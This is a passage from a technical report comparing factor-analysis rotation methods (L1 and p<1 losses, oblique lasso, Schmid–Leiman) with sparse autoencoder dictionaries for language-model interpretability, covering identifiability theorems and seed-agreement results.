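$$Q_p(\Lambda) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\lambda_{ij}|^p, \qquad 0 < p \le 1,$$

in which $p = 1$ is the familiar L1 norm and smaller values come closer to counting the nonzero loadings.

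They prove that if the true loadings have perfect simple structure, and no column is a combination of the others, then the true loadings are the only minimiser for every $p$ in this range, apart from the order and signs of the factors. The factors can be correlated to any degree, as long as none is redundant. Jennrich had shown in 2006 that perfect simple structure minimises such losses, but not that it is the only minimiser for the L1 norm.

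For $p = 1$, the triangle inequality gives a lower bound on the sum of absolute loadings. Each test's row in $A$ is a vector, and its rotated loadings are its coordinates along the unit-length axes. The absolute values of these coordinates add up to at least the vector's length, with equality only if the vector lies on an axis. The sum for all six tests is therefore at least 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and only perfect simple structure reaches this minimum. The orthogonal lasso could not get below 6.48 because its axes had to stay at right angles.

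The guarantee lapses once some tests load on several factors, and then the choice of $p$ can matter. Liu and colleagues construct an example with seven variables and two factors that really are uncorrelated:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

The true loadings minimise the loss with $p = 0.5$ but not with $p = 1$, where the minimiser has fewer zeros. Tilting the second axis slightly towards the first shows why. The three mixed variables' loadings on factor 1 shrink, and the total reduction is proportional to the sum of their loadings on factor 2, which is 1.55. Variables 2 and 4 acquire false loadings on factor 1, which add an amount proportional to 1.31. The reduction is larger than the increase, so the L1 sum falls, though only from 5.69 to about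 5.68 at a tilt of 5°. At that tilt, variable 4 has a false loading of about −0.09, variable 2 has one of −0.02, and the factors appear to correlate at 0.09.

Under $p = 0.5$, the same tilt raises the loss. The square root is steep near zero, so the two tiny false loadings add about 0.45, while the loss on the mixed variables falls by less than 0.1. These losses are steep near zero, unlike smooth criteria such as quartimin and geomin, which hardly distinguish a loading of zero from one of 0.02. Liu and colleagues point out that the smooth criteria typically can't recover the exact zeros when tests have cross-loadings, even if the initial loadings contain no error.

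The L1 error is small in this example but can be larger. Liu and colleagues designed a simulation to exaggerate the difference, with 3,000 observations of 18 variables that each load on two of three factors. The $p = 0.5$ rotation had a mean squared error of 0.003 and identified 97% of the true zeros, compared with 0.025 and 73% for the L1 rotation.

Their main simulation is less extreme and probably closer to ordinary use. In the smaller design, nine of 15 variables load on one factor and six on two. In the larger design, half of the 30 variables load on one factor, ten on two and five on three. Both losses have the true loadings as their minimiser in these designs. The mean squared errors per loading, over 500 data sets each, were:

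| Method | 15 variables, N = 400 | 15 variables, N = 1,600 | 30 variables, N = 400 | 30 variables, N = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promax | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Oblimin | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Geomin | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| L1 rotation | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| $p = 0.5$ rotation | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Oblique lasso, weight 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
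| Oblique lasso, weight 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

The choice of rotation matters little here, and geomin does as well as the newer losses, though promax and oblimin improve more slowly as the sample grows. A heavy penalty gives the worst results. It sets real loadings to zero, and more data doesn't correct this.

Smaller values of $p$ also make the loss harder to minimise, because it has many local minima. Liu and colleagues recommend running the L1 rotation ($p = 1$) first and then, as a check, using its solution as the starting point for $p = 0.5$. When they did this with a 50-item personality questionnaire answered by 609 British men, the two sets of loadings were similar. The factor correlation that differed most was between conscientiousness and emotional stability, which was 0.15 for $p = 1$ and 0.01 for $p = 0.5$.

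### Estimating the correlations along with the loadings

The oblique lasso belongs in the same table as the rotations because L1 rotation is its limiting case. Liu and colleagues prove that as the penalty weight shrinks to zero, the penalised estimate with $\Phi$ free approaches the oblique rotation that minimises the same loss, provided the estimate changes continuously. Hirose and Yamamoto had already found this link for uncorrelated factors. Choosing between rotation and penalised estimation therefore amounts to choosing a penalty weight. With plenty of data, the best weight is close to zero, and rotation gives nearly the same estimate with less computation. A larger weight can help when there are few observations and many variables.

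Hirose and Yamamoto estimate $\Lambda$, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ together with the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current parameters and the test scores to infer the students' abilities, which are the unobserved factors. The second updates the parameters and needs only two summaries from the first, the expected covariance $b_{ij}$ between test $i$ and factor $j$, and a matrix $C$ of the factors' expected variances and covariances.

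The second step then resembles a lasso regression of each test on the factors. Coordinate descent updates one loading at a time while holding the others still. It computes the value that would be best without a penalty,

$$\tilde\lambda_{ij} = \frac{b_{ij} - \sum_{k \ne j} c_{kj}\,\lambda_{ik}}{c_{jj}},$$

and then applies the lasso's step towards zero, which here has size $\psi_i\rho/c_{jj}$, where $\psi_i$ is the test's unique variance. A noisy test has a large $\psi_i$, so its loadings shrink more. The subtraction in the numerator removes whatever the other factors already explain. If the factors correlate, a mathematical test can therefore covary with verbal ability and still get a verbal loading of zero.

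Next the algorithm updates the unique variances by a formula and the factor correlations by minimising $\log|\Phi| + \mathrm{tr}(\Phi^{-1}C)$. Without restrictions the solution would be $\Phi = C$, but the diagonal of $\Phi$ has to stay at 1, so Hirose and Yamamoto use a numerical optimiser to find the off-diagonal entries. The penalty discourages false loadings but doesn't apply to $\Phi$, so the model can account for a correlation between two groups of tests by correlating their factors, without cross-loadings.

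They compute a series of solutions, starting with a penalty so strong that all loadings are zero and relaxing it in steps. They then use the lasso solutions as starting points for the MC+ penalty, which they bring gradually closer to a plain cutoff. This reduces the risk of stopping at a poor local solution. A second, very weak penalty keeps the unique variances from falling to zero, a long-standing problem in factor analysis that also slows the algorithm.

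### How many zeros are enough

The analyst has to determine how much of each test's variance is unique to it and which of the many equivalent loading tables is correct. No algorithm can recover the loadings if a different sparse table fits the covariances equally well.

*Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026) shows when correlated factors can be recovered if the analyst knows in advance that certain loadings are zero. A general invertible transformation of $K$ factors has $K^2$ free entries, so ruling out every alternative solution takes $K^2$ constraints. Requiring the factors to be uncorrelated with unit variance provides $K(K+1)/2$ of them, and the other $K(K-1)/2$ must come from known zeros in the loadings. If the factors may correlate, fixing their variances provides only $K$ constraints, so the analyst needs $K(K-1)$ known zeros, twice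 as many. With four factors, that means six known zeros in the orthogonal model and 12 in the oblique one.

The zeros also have to be in the right places. In the oblique case, each factor needs at least $K-1$ tests that don't depend on it, and those tests must differ enough in their loadings on the other factors. If one factor has fewer, extra zeros elsewhere can't make up for it. Placement matters in the orthogonal case too. Suppose there are three factors, the first test has a zero loading on factor 1, and the second has zero loadings on factors 2 and 3. These are the required three zeros, but factors 2 and 3 can still rotate freely against each other.

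One convenient arrangement is to have a "pure" test, or anchor, for each factor, which loads only on that factor. Each factor then gets its $K-1$ zeros from the other factors' pure tests. All the tests in the six-test example are pure, so one verbal and one mathematical test would be enough to fix the axes.

Knowing where the zeros are makes a big difference, because an oblique rotation can produce $K-1$ zeros for a factor in any data. The analyst picks $K-1$ tests and turns the axes until those tests load zero on the factor. With two factors, any single test can be given a zero loading on one of them. An exploratory analyst, who has to discover the zeros, therefore learns nothing from the first $K-1$ in a column. Only additional zeros are evidence of simple structure. The six tests have three zeros per factor, two more than rotation could produce in any data.

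The other question, separating shared from unique variance, also depends on the pattern of loadings. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, draw a model as a graph with an arrow from each factor to every test that loads on it. They ask whether the covariance matrix determines the loadings up to sign for almost all possible values. A necessary condition in their setting is that each factor has at least three arrows. With three pure tests the calculation is easy: for vocabulary, reading and grammar,

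$$\lambda_{\text{vocabulary}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{vocabulary,reading}}\;\sigma_{\text{vocabulary,grammar}}}{\sigma_{\text{reading,grammar}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.81}{0.81}} = 0.9.$$

For more tangled patterns, the standard condition is Anderson and Rubin's from 1956. After any one test is deleted, the remaining tests must contain two separate groups of $K$ tests, each with loadings of full rank, which requires at least $2K+1$ tests in total. The matching criterion of Sturma and colleagues applies a similar check to one factor at a time, using smaller groups of tests and setting aside factors already solved. Among patterns with up to seven tests and three factors, they counted 562 in which the factors can be ordered so that each has a test no later factor affects. The covariances determine the loadings in 174 of these patterns, of which 150 meet the 1956 condition and 172 meet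 the matching criterion. An extended version of the criterion can also show that the loadings are determined in some patterns with no pure tests, so pure tests help but aren't necessary.

These graphical conditions assume independent factors and don't carry over directly to the oblique model. Correlation between factors adds unknowns, but it also adds information. If verbal and mathematical ability correlate, an analyst can replace grammar with algebra in the formula above and get √(0.81 × 0.486 / 0.486) = 0.9 again, so two pure tests per factor are enough. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the last two covariances are zero and the formula is undefined. Most work on nonlinear models also assumes independent factors. For example, *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) uses sparsity to identify the factors behind a neural network's outputs, but gives those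 factors independent normal priors.

### Ten rotations on five data sets

On real data, the true loadings are unknown, but one can still measure how simple the estimated loadings are. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, propose an index from 0 to 1. It is the geometric mean of the share of the variables' variance that the factors explain and the sparseness of the loadings. Since rotation doesn't change the explained variance, rotations differ on the index only because of sparseness. On five well-known data sets, they compared ten rotations, five that gave uncorrelated factors and five that gave correlated ones.

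| Data | Variables, factors | Best orthogonal index | Best oblique index | Typical factor correlation in the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine chemistry | 13, 3 | 0.490 | 0.520 (promax) | 0.26 |
| Psychological tests | 24, 4 | 0.440 | 0.489 (infomax) | 0.44 |
| Breast cancer | 10, 2 | 0.482 | 0.508 (promax) | 0.34 |
| Boston housing | 13, 3 | 0.511 | 0.601 (promax) | 0.61 |
| Personality items | 26, 5 | 0.478 | 0.496 (promax) | 0.24 |

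The last column is the root mean square of the correlations between factors. An oblique rotation comes first every time, and the gap is widest for the housing data, where the factors correlate most strongly. For the personality items, all the orthogonal rotations are within 5% of the best score. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues attribute this to the five personality traits being nearly independent.

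Every orthogonal rotation is also a permissible oblique one, so the best possible oblique score can't be lower than the best orthogonal score, and it is not very surprising that an oblique rotation wins. A particular oblique method can still score lower, as geomin does against varimax on the wine data, but the size of the gap is more informative than which rotation wins. For the six tests, where the true loadings are known, the index ranks them highest, as it should, at about 0.60, compared with 0.51 for varimax and 0.43 for the lopsided solution.

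Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues break near-ties with a second set of checks based on Thurstone's idea of simple structure. One check requires each factor to have at least as many negligible loadings (0.10 or less) as there are factors, which is one more than rotation alone can produce. The five best rotations of the psychological tests all pass this check for every factor, while the four best rotations of the wine data all fail it for two of the three factors. The wine loadings may be simpler after promax than after varimax, but they give little reason to believe that there was a sparse structure to recover.

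### The case for uncorrelated factors

All these methods pursue Thurstone's simple structure, and Thurstone himself thought it arbitrary to require uncorrelated factors. Cui and Xu quote him as saying that mental traits need not be uncorrelated any more than height and weight. They add that researchers in psychology and education now choose correlated factors more often. There are still legitimate reasons to keep factors uncorrelated.

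Orthogonal factors have some practical advantages. In an orthogonal model, a test's loading on a factor is also its correlation with that factor, and the test's squared loadings add up to the variance that the factors explain. In an oblique model, loadings and correlations can differ. In the six-test example, algebra has a loading of zero on verbal ability but correlates with it at 0.54, so readers need both the table of loadings and the table of correlations. Dividing the explained variance among correlated factors also requires a convention. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues have to convert the factors to uncorrelated ones before they can weight them in their index.

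Estimation is also harder in the oblique case. Cui and Xu show that the likelihood can become almost flat in some directions, even after the analyst has imposed enough zeros, and they needed new techniques to prove that the estimates converge. Their error bounds for the loadings still shrink at the same rate as under the corresponding orthogonal conditions, so the problem is worse in small samples.

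In Hirose and Yamamoto's largest simulated model, with 100 variables and factors that correlate at 0.6, the lasso with uncorrelated factors had a slightly lower error than the lasso with correlated factors at 50 observations (15.5 against 17.2) and at 100 (11.9 against 12.4), when BIC set the penalty. The oblique lasso had the lower error only at 200. Wrongly assuming that factors are uncorrelated can thus produce less error than estimating their correlations, at least with a penalty that shrinks large loadings. With MC+, which mostly avoids that shrinkage, the oblique model had a much lower error even at 50 observations (7.7 against 27.4).

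Another objection is that the factor correlations depend on the criterion. On the housing data, the typical correlation is 0.47 under geomin and 0.61 under promax, and on the psychological tests it ranges from 0.31 under oblimin to 0.48 under promax. For each dataset, all of these solutions fit equally well. The definition of $T$ also allows two axes to be very close together, as long as they don't coincide. If two factors correlate at 0.95, only about a tenth of each factor's variance is not shared with the other, and it is doubtful whether the analyst has found two things. Component losses offer some protection because loadings grow as the axes get closer, but an analyst should still check $\Phi$ before naming the factors.

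The most serious problem is that an oblique method can report correlations between factors that are uncorrelated, the opposite of the mistake the orthogonal lasso makes when the true factors correlate. Suppose that verbal and mathematical ability are uncorrelated, but every verbal test requires a little mathematics and every mathematical test a little reading, so that each test loads 0.9 on its main ability and 0.2 on the other. The tests again point in two directions. An oblique rotation puts an axis along each and reports loadings of 0.92 and 0 on two abilities that correlate at 0.42. This perfect simple structure is wrong because the true loadings are less sparse than the sparsest description of the data. Varimax would get this example right. So anyone who doubts that the real loadings are sparse has no strong reason to prefer oblique methods.

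### One covariance, two descriptions

The two camps are also closer than their vocabulary suggests, because a set of correlated factors is equivalent to a larger set of uncorrelated ones. The Schmid–Leiman transformation makes the conversion. It treats the factor correlations as data and fits a factor model to them in turn, with one general factor at the top:

$$\Phi = gg' + \Delta.$$

Here $g$ holds the loadings of the original factors on the general one, and the diagonal matrix $\Delta$ holds the variance that each original factor has left over. Substituting this into the covariance of the tests gives

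$$\Lambda\Phi\Lambda' = (\Lambda g)(\Lambda g)' + (\Lambda\Delta^{1/2})(\Lambda\Delta^{1/2})'.$$

The first term belongs to a general factor that affects every test. The second belongs to group factors, one for each original factor, with the general part removed. The general and group factors are all uncorrelated with one another.

For the six tests, both entries of $g$ are √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and both entries of $\Delta$ are 0.4. Each test then loads 0.9 × 0.77 ≈ 0.70 on general ability and 0.9 × √0.4 ≈ 0.57 on its group factor. These are the loadings of the three-factor orthogonal solution described earlier. With only two original factors, the data determine only the product of the two entries of $g$, so setting them equal is a convention. With three or more original factors, the correlations can determine $g$.

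The two descriptions imply exactly the same covariances, but the oblique one has six nonzero loadings and the Schmid–Leiman version has 12, so a sparsity criterion will favour the oblique one. An analyst who wants the general factor needs another reason to include it, such as a theory that a single ability contributes to all the tests. The group factors also have narrower meanings in the Schmid–Leiman version. Its verbal factor excludes whatever verbal ability shares with mathematics and keeps only 40% of the oblique verbal factor's variance.

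The transformation also forces the ratio of general to specific loading to be the same for every test within a group. A bifactor model drops this restriction and estimates the general and specific loadings separately. It can therefore fit data that the oblique model can't, so an analyst can test whether the restriction holds. Holzinger and Swineford's 1939 monograph on the 24 psychological tests presented a "bi-factor solution", as its title states. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues, working with scores from the same study, describe four correlated factors for spatial, verbal, speed and memory tasks. The choice of uncorrelated or correlated factors doesn't by itself show whether the two analyses disagree about the children's abilities.

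## Which part of the factor-analysis result applies to dictionaries

Hirose and Yamamoto's false loadings came from requiring sparse loadings and uncorrelated factors at the same time. An SAE also requires sparsity, but in its codes, which at first look more like factors than loadings. Whether an SAE can produce the same error depends on how we match the parts of the two models. The matching below is original to this report, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

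### Tokens as students, or tokens as tests

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let each row of $X$ be the activation vector of one token, minus the decoder's bias, and let each row of $Z$ be that token's code. If the dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly, then

$$X = Z D^T,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the atoms, as before.

The obvious comparison treats tokens as students and neurons as tests, so that every token has a score on every neuron. Leaving the averages aside, the covariances between neurons over $N$ tokens are

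$$\tfrac{1}{N} X^T X = D \left(\tfrac{1}{N} Z^T Z\right) D^T.$$

This has the form $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^T$, where the atoms are the loadings and $\Phi$ is the covariation of the codes. On this reading, an SAE would repeat the 2013 mistake only if it forced its codes to be uncorrelated and also pushed most entries of each atom to zero, so that each atom involved only a few neurons. Standard SAEs do neither, and the linear representation hypothesis gives no reason to expect atoms to involve only a few neurons.

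One can also compare tokens with each other:

$$X X^T = Z \left(D^T D\right) Z^T.$$

This matrix also has the form $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^T$, with tokens as the tests, codes as the loadings and the Gram matrix of the atoms as $\Phi$. The neurons correspond to the students, since each neuron supplies one observation of every token. A sparsity penalty on the codes is therefore a sparsity penalty on the loadings, and requiring the atoms to be orthogonal means requiring $\Phi = I$.

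| In factor analysis | Tokens as students | Tokens as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Tokens | Neurons |
| Tests | Neurons | Tokens |
| Sparse loadings | Atoms, which are not sparse | Codes, which are sparse |
| Factor correlations | Correlations between codes | Cosines between atoms |
| Uncorrelated factors | Uncorrelated codes | Orthogonal atoms |

Only the right-hand column has the sparsity where Hirose and Yamamoto had it. Their result is therefore a reason not to force atoms to be orthogonal when the network's feature directions are oblique. It does not by itself show that correlated codes are harmful, although they can cause harm in another way, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data.

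### Two atoms 53° apart

Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have a cosine of 0.6, so that in suitable coordinates they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Four kinds of input are equally common, containing neither feature, only "December", only "Christmas", or both. When present, a feature always has strength 0.9. An orthogonal dictionary for the same plane has codes $ZG$ instead of $Z$, where $GG^T = D^T D$, just as the orthogonal factor model had loadings $\Lambda G$ instead of $\Lambda$.

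| Input | Activation | Code with the true atoms | Code with orthogonal atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| December only | (0.90, 0) | (0.90, 0) | (0.90, 0) |
| Christmas only | (0.54, 0.72) | (0, 0.90) | (0.54, 0.72) |
| Both | (1.44, 0.72) | (0.90, 0.90) | (1.44, 0.72) |

The Christmas-only input now has the same false value, 0.54, that the mathematical tests had on verbal ability. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four inputs exactly. If the codes can't be negative, the two features' directions must lie between the two orthogonal atoms. As with the six tests, the L1 penalty is then lowest when one atom coincides with either feature's direction.

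A researcher who labels latents by the inputs that activate them would see the first latent fire for both December and Christmas, and might call it "the holiday season". The second would look like a Christmas latent, but its atom represents only the part of Christmas that December doesn't share. This error is easy to miss because the second atom still has a cosine of 0.8 with the true Christmas direction, so a researcher who accepts any match above 0.7 would count both features as recovered.

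In this example the two features occur independently, so their true codes are uncorrelated. But their codes in the orthogonal dictionary correlate at 0.51. Forcing atoms to be orthogonal can therefore produce correlated codes, so correlated codes alone don't show that features co-occur. In the opposite case, where two features often co-occur but have orthogonal directions, $G$ is the identity and an orthogonal dictionary fits the true codes perfectly.

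### Where SAEs differ from the factor model

An SAE usually has more atoms than the activations have dimensions, which in the second matching means more factors than students. So nobody can impose the 2013 constraint on it literally, but the argument still applies to pairs of atoms. Two atoms that match December and Christmas have a cosine of 0.6, so if a rule keeps every cosine below 0.1, at least one of the two features has no matching atom, however many other atoms the SAE has.

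Researchers who want near-orthogonality usually add a penalty to the loss rather than a strict constraint, and the damage then depends on how far the penalty pushes the atoms apart. If the December atom stays in place and the fit stays exact, the false coefficient on the Christmas-only input is 0.54 when the cosine between the atoms is 0, 0.31 when it is 0.3, and 0.12 when it is 0.5. A mild penalty may cause no false coefficient, because the Christmas atom tilts only slightly and the sparsity term removes the tiny coefficient that would correct for the tilt, leaving only a small reconstruction error.

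The reconstruction error from tilting an atom also depends on how common its feature is. A tilted Christmas atom causes error only on inputs about Christmas, while a penalty on the angle applies throughout training. If the penalty weights all pairs of atoms equally, it will move the atoms of rare features further than those of common ones.

Because codes can't be negative, the sign of the cosine matters. If the two directions had a cosine of −0.6, they would be 127° apart, wider than the 90° between orthogonal atoms. The best compromise would turn each atom 18° away from its feature. Each single-feature input would then lose 10% of its squared length in the reconstruction, but it would still activate exactly one latent. So with non-negative codes, orthogonal atoms produce false coefficients for features at acute angles and reconstruction error for features at obtuse ones. *On the Limits of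 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result for extremely sparse features. If no two directions have a positive inner product, the true directions are an optimal solution for an SAE with enough latents, and the codes recover the features fully.

The six tests also had perfect simple structure, which for an SAE would mean at most one active latent per token, whereas real SAEs often allow dozens. Even then, an orthogonal dictionary can't have the true codes if the true atoms are oblique, because $G$ is not the identity. But it is much harder to predict which of the many possible $G$ a sparsity penalty will lead to.

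### Why sparse codes can fix the directions

Factor analysts can't determine the axes from the fit of a normal model alone. If two uncorrelated abilities are normally distributed, a scatter plot of students is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. With sparse codes, a plot of the activations shows the axes. Inputs that contain only December lie along one line, and inputs that contain only Christmas lie along another, 53° from the first. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, also relies on non-normal distributions, but it assumes that the sources are independent.

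Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, worked out how oblique the atoms can be. They consider all dictionaries of unit-length atoms that reproduce the data exactly, and look for the one whose codes have the smallest L1 norm. In their random model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the nonzero values have a normal distribution. They prove that with enough data the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum if

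$$\max_k \sqrt{\sum_{l \neq k} \langle d_k, d_l \rangle^2} < 1 - p.$$

For two atoms, the left-hand side is the absolute value of their cosine. Atoms with a cosine of 0.6 satisfy the condition if each is active on fewer than 40% of inputs. If each is active on 10%, the cosine can be almost 0.9, so sparser codes allow more oblique atoms. The number of samples needed grows only a little faster than the number of atoms. Gribonval and Schnass found no false minima in a two-dimensional example with 1,000 samples, a cosine of 0.05 and $p = 0.7$, even though about half of the samples in that model use both atoms.

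In a larger dictionary, the small cosines add up. With 768 atoms and typical cosines of 0.03, the left-hand side is about 0.83, so each atom could be active on at most 17% of inputs. Most SAEs would easily meet that limit, since their latents are usually active far less often, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes no noise and exactly as many atoms as dimensions. It also doesn't rule out other minima. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

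Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a stronger kind of uniqueness that also covers these wide dictionaries. They assume that every data vector combines at most $k$ of $m$ atoms, and that no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. The second assumption, the spark condition, holds when any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. Given enough samples from every set of $k$ atoms, any dictionary of $m$ atoms that reproduces the data with at most $k$ active per sample must match the original, apart from the order and scaling of its atoms.

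If $k = 1$, every sample lies on the line of one atom, so any rival dictionary needs an atom on the same line. If $k = 2$, each sample lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. The plane of December and Christmas meets the plane of December and snow only along December's line, so the individual atoms can be identified from where the planes intersect. The theorem does not require atoms to be nearly orthogonal, so it allows a pair with a cosine of 0.99 as long as the spark condition holds.

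The argument requires features to occur in different combinations. Suppose December and Christmas always occurred together, with strengths that varied independently. The active features in any sample that involved them would then span a subspace containing their whole plane, so no intersection of these subspaces could separate the two. If codes could take either sign, any two distinct directions in that plane would fit equally well. Very strong dependence between codes can therefore prevent recovery, for a reason unrelated to the orthogonal lasso.

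These theorems also assume enormous samples. For $m$ atoms with $k$ active at a time, Hillar and Sommer's bound for randomly drawn samples is $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$, which is about $10^{98}$ when $m = 4{,}096$ and $k = 40$. That many samples are sufficient, and far fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover any SAE that researchers have trained. It also assumes the number of atoms is known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version for an unknown number of features, which identifies the smallest set that can account for the data.

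In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adapt these ideas to SAEs that don't reconstruct perfectly. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. Their theorem requires low reconstruction error, codes that vary enough, and no two atoms that always occur together. It also requires that, for any two inputs, the Gram matrix of the atoms active on at least one of them has eigenvalues between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$. This keeps the length of a reconstruction close to the length of its code.

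The Gram matrix of the December and Christmas atoms has eigenvalues of 0.4 and 1.6, so $\delta$ is at least 0.6 for any set that contains both. With $\delta$ fixed, the differences between runs vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Oblique atoms therefore cause no problem when the fit is perfect, but otherwise they make the codes more sensitive to the SAE's reconstruction error. This is a better argument for near-orthogonality than any in factor analysis.

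SAEs may meet this condition without much intervention. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured the squared cosines among the 80 latents that responded most strongly to each input. Judging by their figure, the root-mean-square cosine was about 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. The SAE's loss had no term for the angles between atoms, yet the typical pair was nearly orthogonal. Because this is an average, a few pairs could still have cosines of 0.6.

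### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

The uniqueness theorems limit how many atoms a rival dictionary can use on each input. Without that limit, exact reconstruction shows very little. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse SAEs together with related methods such as transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. When features are so rare that two seldom occur together, the loss of an SAE is approximately

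$$\sum_d M_d \left\| w_d - D\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} w_d) \right\|^2,$$

where $w_d$ is the direction of feature $d$ and $M_d$ depends on how often and how strongly the feature occurs alone. This loss is zero whenever the SAE can reconstruct each feature by itself, and Tang and colleagues show an example in which none of the learned directions matches any of the four true ones.

In another example, the orthogonal dictionary for December and Christmas reconstructs both directions exactly with an ordinary ReLU encoder, but its code for Christmas is wrong. If the SAE could use only one latent per input, this dictionary could not reconstruct Christmas, and exact reconstruction would require an atom along each feature. The non-identifiability in Tang and colleagues' theory is therefore compatible with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness result. When an SAE can use more latents than there are features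 present, other dictionaries can also reconstruct the inputs exactly, and a strict enough limit on active latents can rule them out.

Even if the best solution is unique, training may not find it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two orthogonal features and two latents, one of which has stopped firing. The other latent responds to both features, and its decoder output is halfway between them. The total loss is 1, and no change to the active latent can lower it, because one direction can't represent both features. Neither oblique directions nor correlated codes cause this problem, since the features are exactly orthogonal and never occur together. The remedy is to restart the dead latent. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 latents, restarting dead latents lowered the final loss.

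They prove that such points are common. One exists whenever an encoder can divide the features among latents so that some latent responds to several features. The loss at that point is positive, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce it. One such division is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire for one of its special cases. For example, a "dog" latent might fire for every breed except border collies, which have their own latent. The theorem shows that training could stop at such a point, but not how often it does.

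Tang and colleagues' proposed remedy, feature anchoring, starts from a set of known directions. An extra term in the loss pulls some of the encoder directions and atoms towards them, leaving the rest free. It resembles fixing some loadings in advance in factor analysis, except that it fixes atoms. On synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, they counted a feature as recovered if some latent matched it with a cosine above 0.95, leaving out the anchored features:

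| SAE | Recovered, no anchors | Recovered, with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka (several sparsity levels at once) | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |

The TopK SAE recovers most features without anchors, so non-identifiability caused limited harm in this test, at least for designs that directly restrict the number of active latents. The test can't show what happens to strongly oblique features, because its features had cosines of at most 0.1. It also doesn't meet the theory's assumption that at most one feature is present per input on average, since the synthetic inputs contain ten.

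Tang and colleagues report larger gains in other tests, but those gains are harder to interpret. In one test with ReLU SAEs, anchoring 100 of 800 features raised the reported recovery from 0% to 100%. The average best match was only 0.44, so the cutoff for recovery must have been far below 0.95. On image embeddings from the model CLIP, 30 anchors raised the average match from 0.52 to 0.85 for a TopK SAE. The true features there are unknown, so they used the averages of labelled image classes instead. Their theory also assumes that features are independent, which they list as a limitation because real concepts are often correlated.

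### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE found the one correct dictionary, it should find the same one from another random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

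The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they can't all be noise. This problem is milder than the one factor analysts face with normally distributed factors, because two SAEs that differed only by an arbitrary rotation would share hardly any latents.

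Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss. Another possible explanation is that the network has more features than the SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection of real features. Wider SAEs might then be expected to agree more. They agree less, though their additional latents may represent rarer features, of which there could be many. Longer training increased the overlap, which fits incomplete optimisation, and allowing more active latents decreased it.

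SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. But in Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, the ReLU SAE recovered no features, while the TopK SAE recovered most of them. The two experiments used different data and measures, but together they suggest that agreement across seeds does not prove correctness. Similarly, the orthogonal lasso gave much the same wrong loadings, up to a mirror image, from any large sample of the six tests.

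Agreement between atoms doesn't guarantee agreement between codes either. If a dictionary has three atoms in one plane and an SAE can use two at a time, there are three ways to write almost any vector in that plane, and two encoders can choose differently. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this and therefore measure both kinds of agreement. For their Pythia SAEs, the averages over pairs of seeds were:

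| SAE | Cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Codes of either sign | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Either sign, near-orthogonality term | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Either sign, near-orthogonality term, multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 |

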